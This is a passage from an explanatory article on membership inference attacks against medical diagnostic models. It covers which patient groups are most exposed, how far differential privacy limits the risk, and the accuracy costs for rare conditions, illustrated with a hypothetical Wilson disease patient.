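| Emergency department records (MIMIC-IV-ED) | 418,007 | 201,213 | 2.1 |

For each dataset, they trained 200 diagnostic models, each on a random half of the patients. About 100 models had therefore trained on any given patient and about 100 hadn't. For each record, they compared the two groups' confidence in the correct answer and calculated

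$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\left(\frac{m_{\text{in}} - m_{\text{out}}}{\sqrt{s_{\text{in}}^2 + s_{\text{out}}^2}}\right),$$

where $m$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the confidence (on a log-odds scale) for models trained with and without the patient. If the means are 3 and 1 and both standard deviations are 0.8, the AUC is 0.96. A patient's score is the highest AUC among their records, because identifying one record is enough to show that the patient was in the data.

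In every dataset, the attack was nearly perfect for a few patients, although its overall success was close to guessing. An average can hide such cases. If 10 patients out of 10,000 have an AUC of 1 and everyone else has 0.5, the average is 0.5005. Chance is unlikely to explain the highest scores, because with 200 models the standard error of an AUC near 0.5 is only about 0.04. The researchers had also taken steps to prevent overfitting.

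These attacks need only one prediction from the model. Some emergency patients remained highly exposed even when the attacker knew only basic facts about them, such as age, sex, symptoms and vital signs.

Knolle and colleagues also attacked two public chest X-ray models, using a third public model for comparison and without training any models themselves. The attacks reached AUCs of 0.61 and 0.65. The training records and the other records came from different hospitals, so the attacks may partly have detected which hospital a record came from.

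On the skin photographs, the share of patients with an AUC of at least 0.95 rose steeply with more powerful models. It was zero for the smallest network, 1 in 10,000 for a larger one, 1 in 1,000 for a vision transformer trained on 64-pixel images and 1 in 10 for the same design trained on 128-pixel images. The dataset doesn't identify patients, so the researchers counted each image as a separate patient.

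Model size alone doesn't explain this increase. The last step, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, came with larger images, and the model with the highest risk had also been pretrained on more than 14 million ordinary photographs. Diagnoses of skin conditions became more accurate as the risk rose, which fits Feldman's argument. On the CheXpert X-rays, risk also rose with model capacity, but the transformers diagnosed less accurately than the smaller networks, so some memorisation brings no gain in accuracy.

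### Which groups face the most risk

Knolle and colleagues compared groups by checking whose records were among the 1% with the highest AUC in each dataset. If risk were equal across groups, this top 1% would include 1% of each group's records. The last column is derived from their figures.

| Group | Change in share, most exposed 1% compared with the whole dataset | Share of the group's records in the most exposed 1% |
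|---|---|---|
| Emergency: Black patients | +31% | 1.3% |
| Emergency: patients with Medicaid insurance | +126% | 2.3% |
| Emergency: patients with cancer | +18% | 1.2% |
| Mammograms: benign findings | +60% | 1.6% |
| Mammograms: findings suspicious of cancer | +1,179% | 12.8% |
| Mammograms: almost entirely fatty breasts | +90% | 1.9% |
| Mammograms: extremely dense breasts | +755% | 8.6% |

The mammogram models learned only to predict breast density, without tumour labels, yet images with suspicious findings were far more exposed than others. Most of the strongly overrepresented groups made up less than 20% of their dataset, but group size correlated only weakly to moderately with risk, so it is only part of the explanation.

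Knolle and colleagues conclude that a tradeoff between privacy and performance is inevitable, particularly for rare diseases. Their results fit Feldman's theory, but they didn't test whether the models would have been less accurate without the exposed records. They studied membership inference on diagnostic models and left open whether the same patients would be most at risk from extraction.

### Why ε = 1 wasn't enough for some patients

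Training with differential privacy reduced the risk, and a smaller ε reduced it further. At ε = 1, however, some patients had a higher AUC than the guarantee seemed to allow. The guarantee covered single records, but the audit compared models trained on all of a patient's records with models trained on none of them.

For Gaussian noise, the highest possible AUC is $\Phi(\mu/\sqrt{2})$. With ε = 1 and the δ used for the electrocardiograms, μ is about 0.3, so the limit for one record is about 0.58. For a patient with ten records, μ could be as high as 3, which raises the limit to 0.98. The AUC for a patient with ten similar records can therefore exceed 0.58 even if the training software has no errors.

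Sampling error could explain some of the excess. An estimate with a standard error of 0.04 will sometimes exceed 0.58 by chance, especially when the researchers keep only each patient's highest score. Knolle and colleagues recommend a privacy guarantee that covers all of a patient's records together.

### Differential privacy and small groups

Feldman's theory predicts that such a guarantee will reduce accuracy more for small groups. In one example, training on a record can raise the chance of predicting its label correctly by at most 50 percentage points. This limit adds about 1.5 percentage points to the error for a group with 50,000 examples, and about 3.5 for an otherwise identical group with 10,000.

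*Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2019) reports a much larger difference in an experiment with handwritten digits. The experiment used only 500 training images of the digit 8 and about 6,000 of each other digit. Without differential privacy, accuracy was 97% for 8 and 99% for 2. With DP-SGD at ε = 6.23, it fell to 77% for 8 but only to 98% for 2.

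A batch of 256 images contained two or three 8s and about 28 of each other digit. After clipping, two or three gradients can't change the model much, and the noise is as strong as it is for the other digits. With clipping alone or noise alone, accuracy on 8 was 93%, higher than with both.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov saw the same pattern when they classified faces by gender, where the small group was darker-skinned people, and tweets by sentiment, where it was tweets in African-American English. Group size was not the only factor, however, because in a test with wildlife photographs the private model did well on reptiles even though they were fairly rare in the training data. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) attributes unequal losses to clipping, unequal numbers of examples, and differences in how strongly the data signal each class.

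Attempts to fix this have had mixed results. Other researchers had suggested that the problem mostly disappears if developers choose training settings for the private model. *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (Demelius, Kowald and colleagues, 2025) tested this on six datasets at ε = 5. DP-SGD widened the accuracy gap between groups on four of them when it used settings chosen for ordinary training. Choosing settings for the private model narrowed the gap on three datasets but eliminated the effect of DP-SGD on only one.

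Demelius and colleagues also tested a version of DP-SGD that scales down all gradients by the same factor instead of shortening only the long ones, so that clipping doesn't change the direction of the average. After tuning, this version had a smaller accuracy gap than ordinary DP-SGD on only two of the six datasets.

A method can also make privacy more equal across groups without doing the same for accuracy. *On the Fairness of Privacy Protection* (2025) describes a version of DP-SGD that narrows the differences in privacy risk between groups. It slightly reduces accuracy and does not remove existing unfairness in the model's predictions. In *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026), differential privacy protected every subgroup well against membership inference, but the models learned almost nothing about some of them. Adding methods intended to make predictions fairer helped some subgroups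 and harmed others.

Results from medical imaging are more encouraging. In *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* (2023), Berrada, De and colleagues privately fine-tuned models that had been pretrained on other images. Accuracy was within a few percentage points of the best non-private results on four datasets, two of them medical. Gaps between demographic groups were no larger in the private medical models than in ordinary ones. *Private, fair and accurate* (2023) likewise found only a mild effect on fairness in two medical datasets.

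These studies compared groups such as men and women or younger and older patients, which are usually far larger than the group of people with a rare disease. *Differential privacy for medical deep learning* (2025), a review, notes that most evaluations divide patients into only two groups at a time and overlook combinations such as older women. A comparison of men and women could also miss a model's failure on every patient with Wilson disease if the model worked equally well for both sexes.

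### What protection would mean for Patient G

A model trained without Patient G's note would choose the metabolic clinic for such a patient about 10% of the time. Differential privacy limits how much the note can change that probability, and the formula for this limit is the same as the one for an attacker's success. The table assumes that δ is negligible and that the guarantee covers everything in the data about Patient G.

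| ε | Highest chance of the right clinic for Patient G's symptoms |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11% |
| 1 | 27% |
| 2 | 74% |
| 4 | 98% |

At ε = 1, the next patient with Wilson disease will probably go to the wrong clinic. At ε = 4, the guarantee permits the right answer, but it also permits an attacker to become almost certain that Patient G was in the data. In practice, DP-SGD would learn much less from one note than these limits allow. In the experiment with invented facts, a fact had to appear 60 times per epoch for a private model to learn it, even at ε = 30.

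Public pretraining can avoid this conflict when public data covers the rare case. Textbooks describe Wilson disease, so a pretrained model may have already learned that tremor and liver damage can occur together, which would make Feldman's third premise false. But pretraining can't supply a pattern that appears only in private records. Without differential privacy, a pretrained model can also still expose patients whose data was used for fine-tuning, as in the skin photograph example.

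For diseases that public data don't cover, the hospital could accept lower accuracy from the model and have doctors review unusual cases. It could also follow Feldman's suggestion and give different groups different privacy parameters where the gain in accuracy justifies the risk. That would mean weaker protection for Patient G, whose record is probably already among the most exposed.
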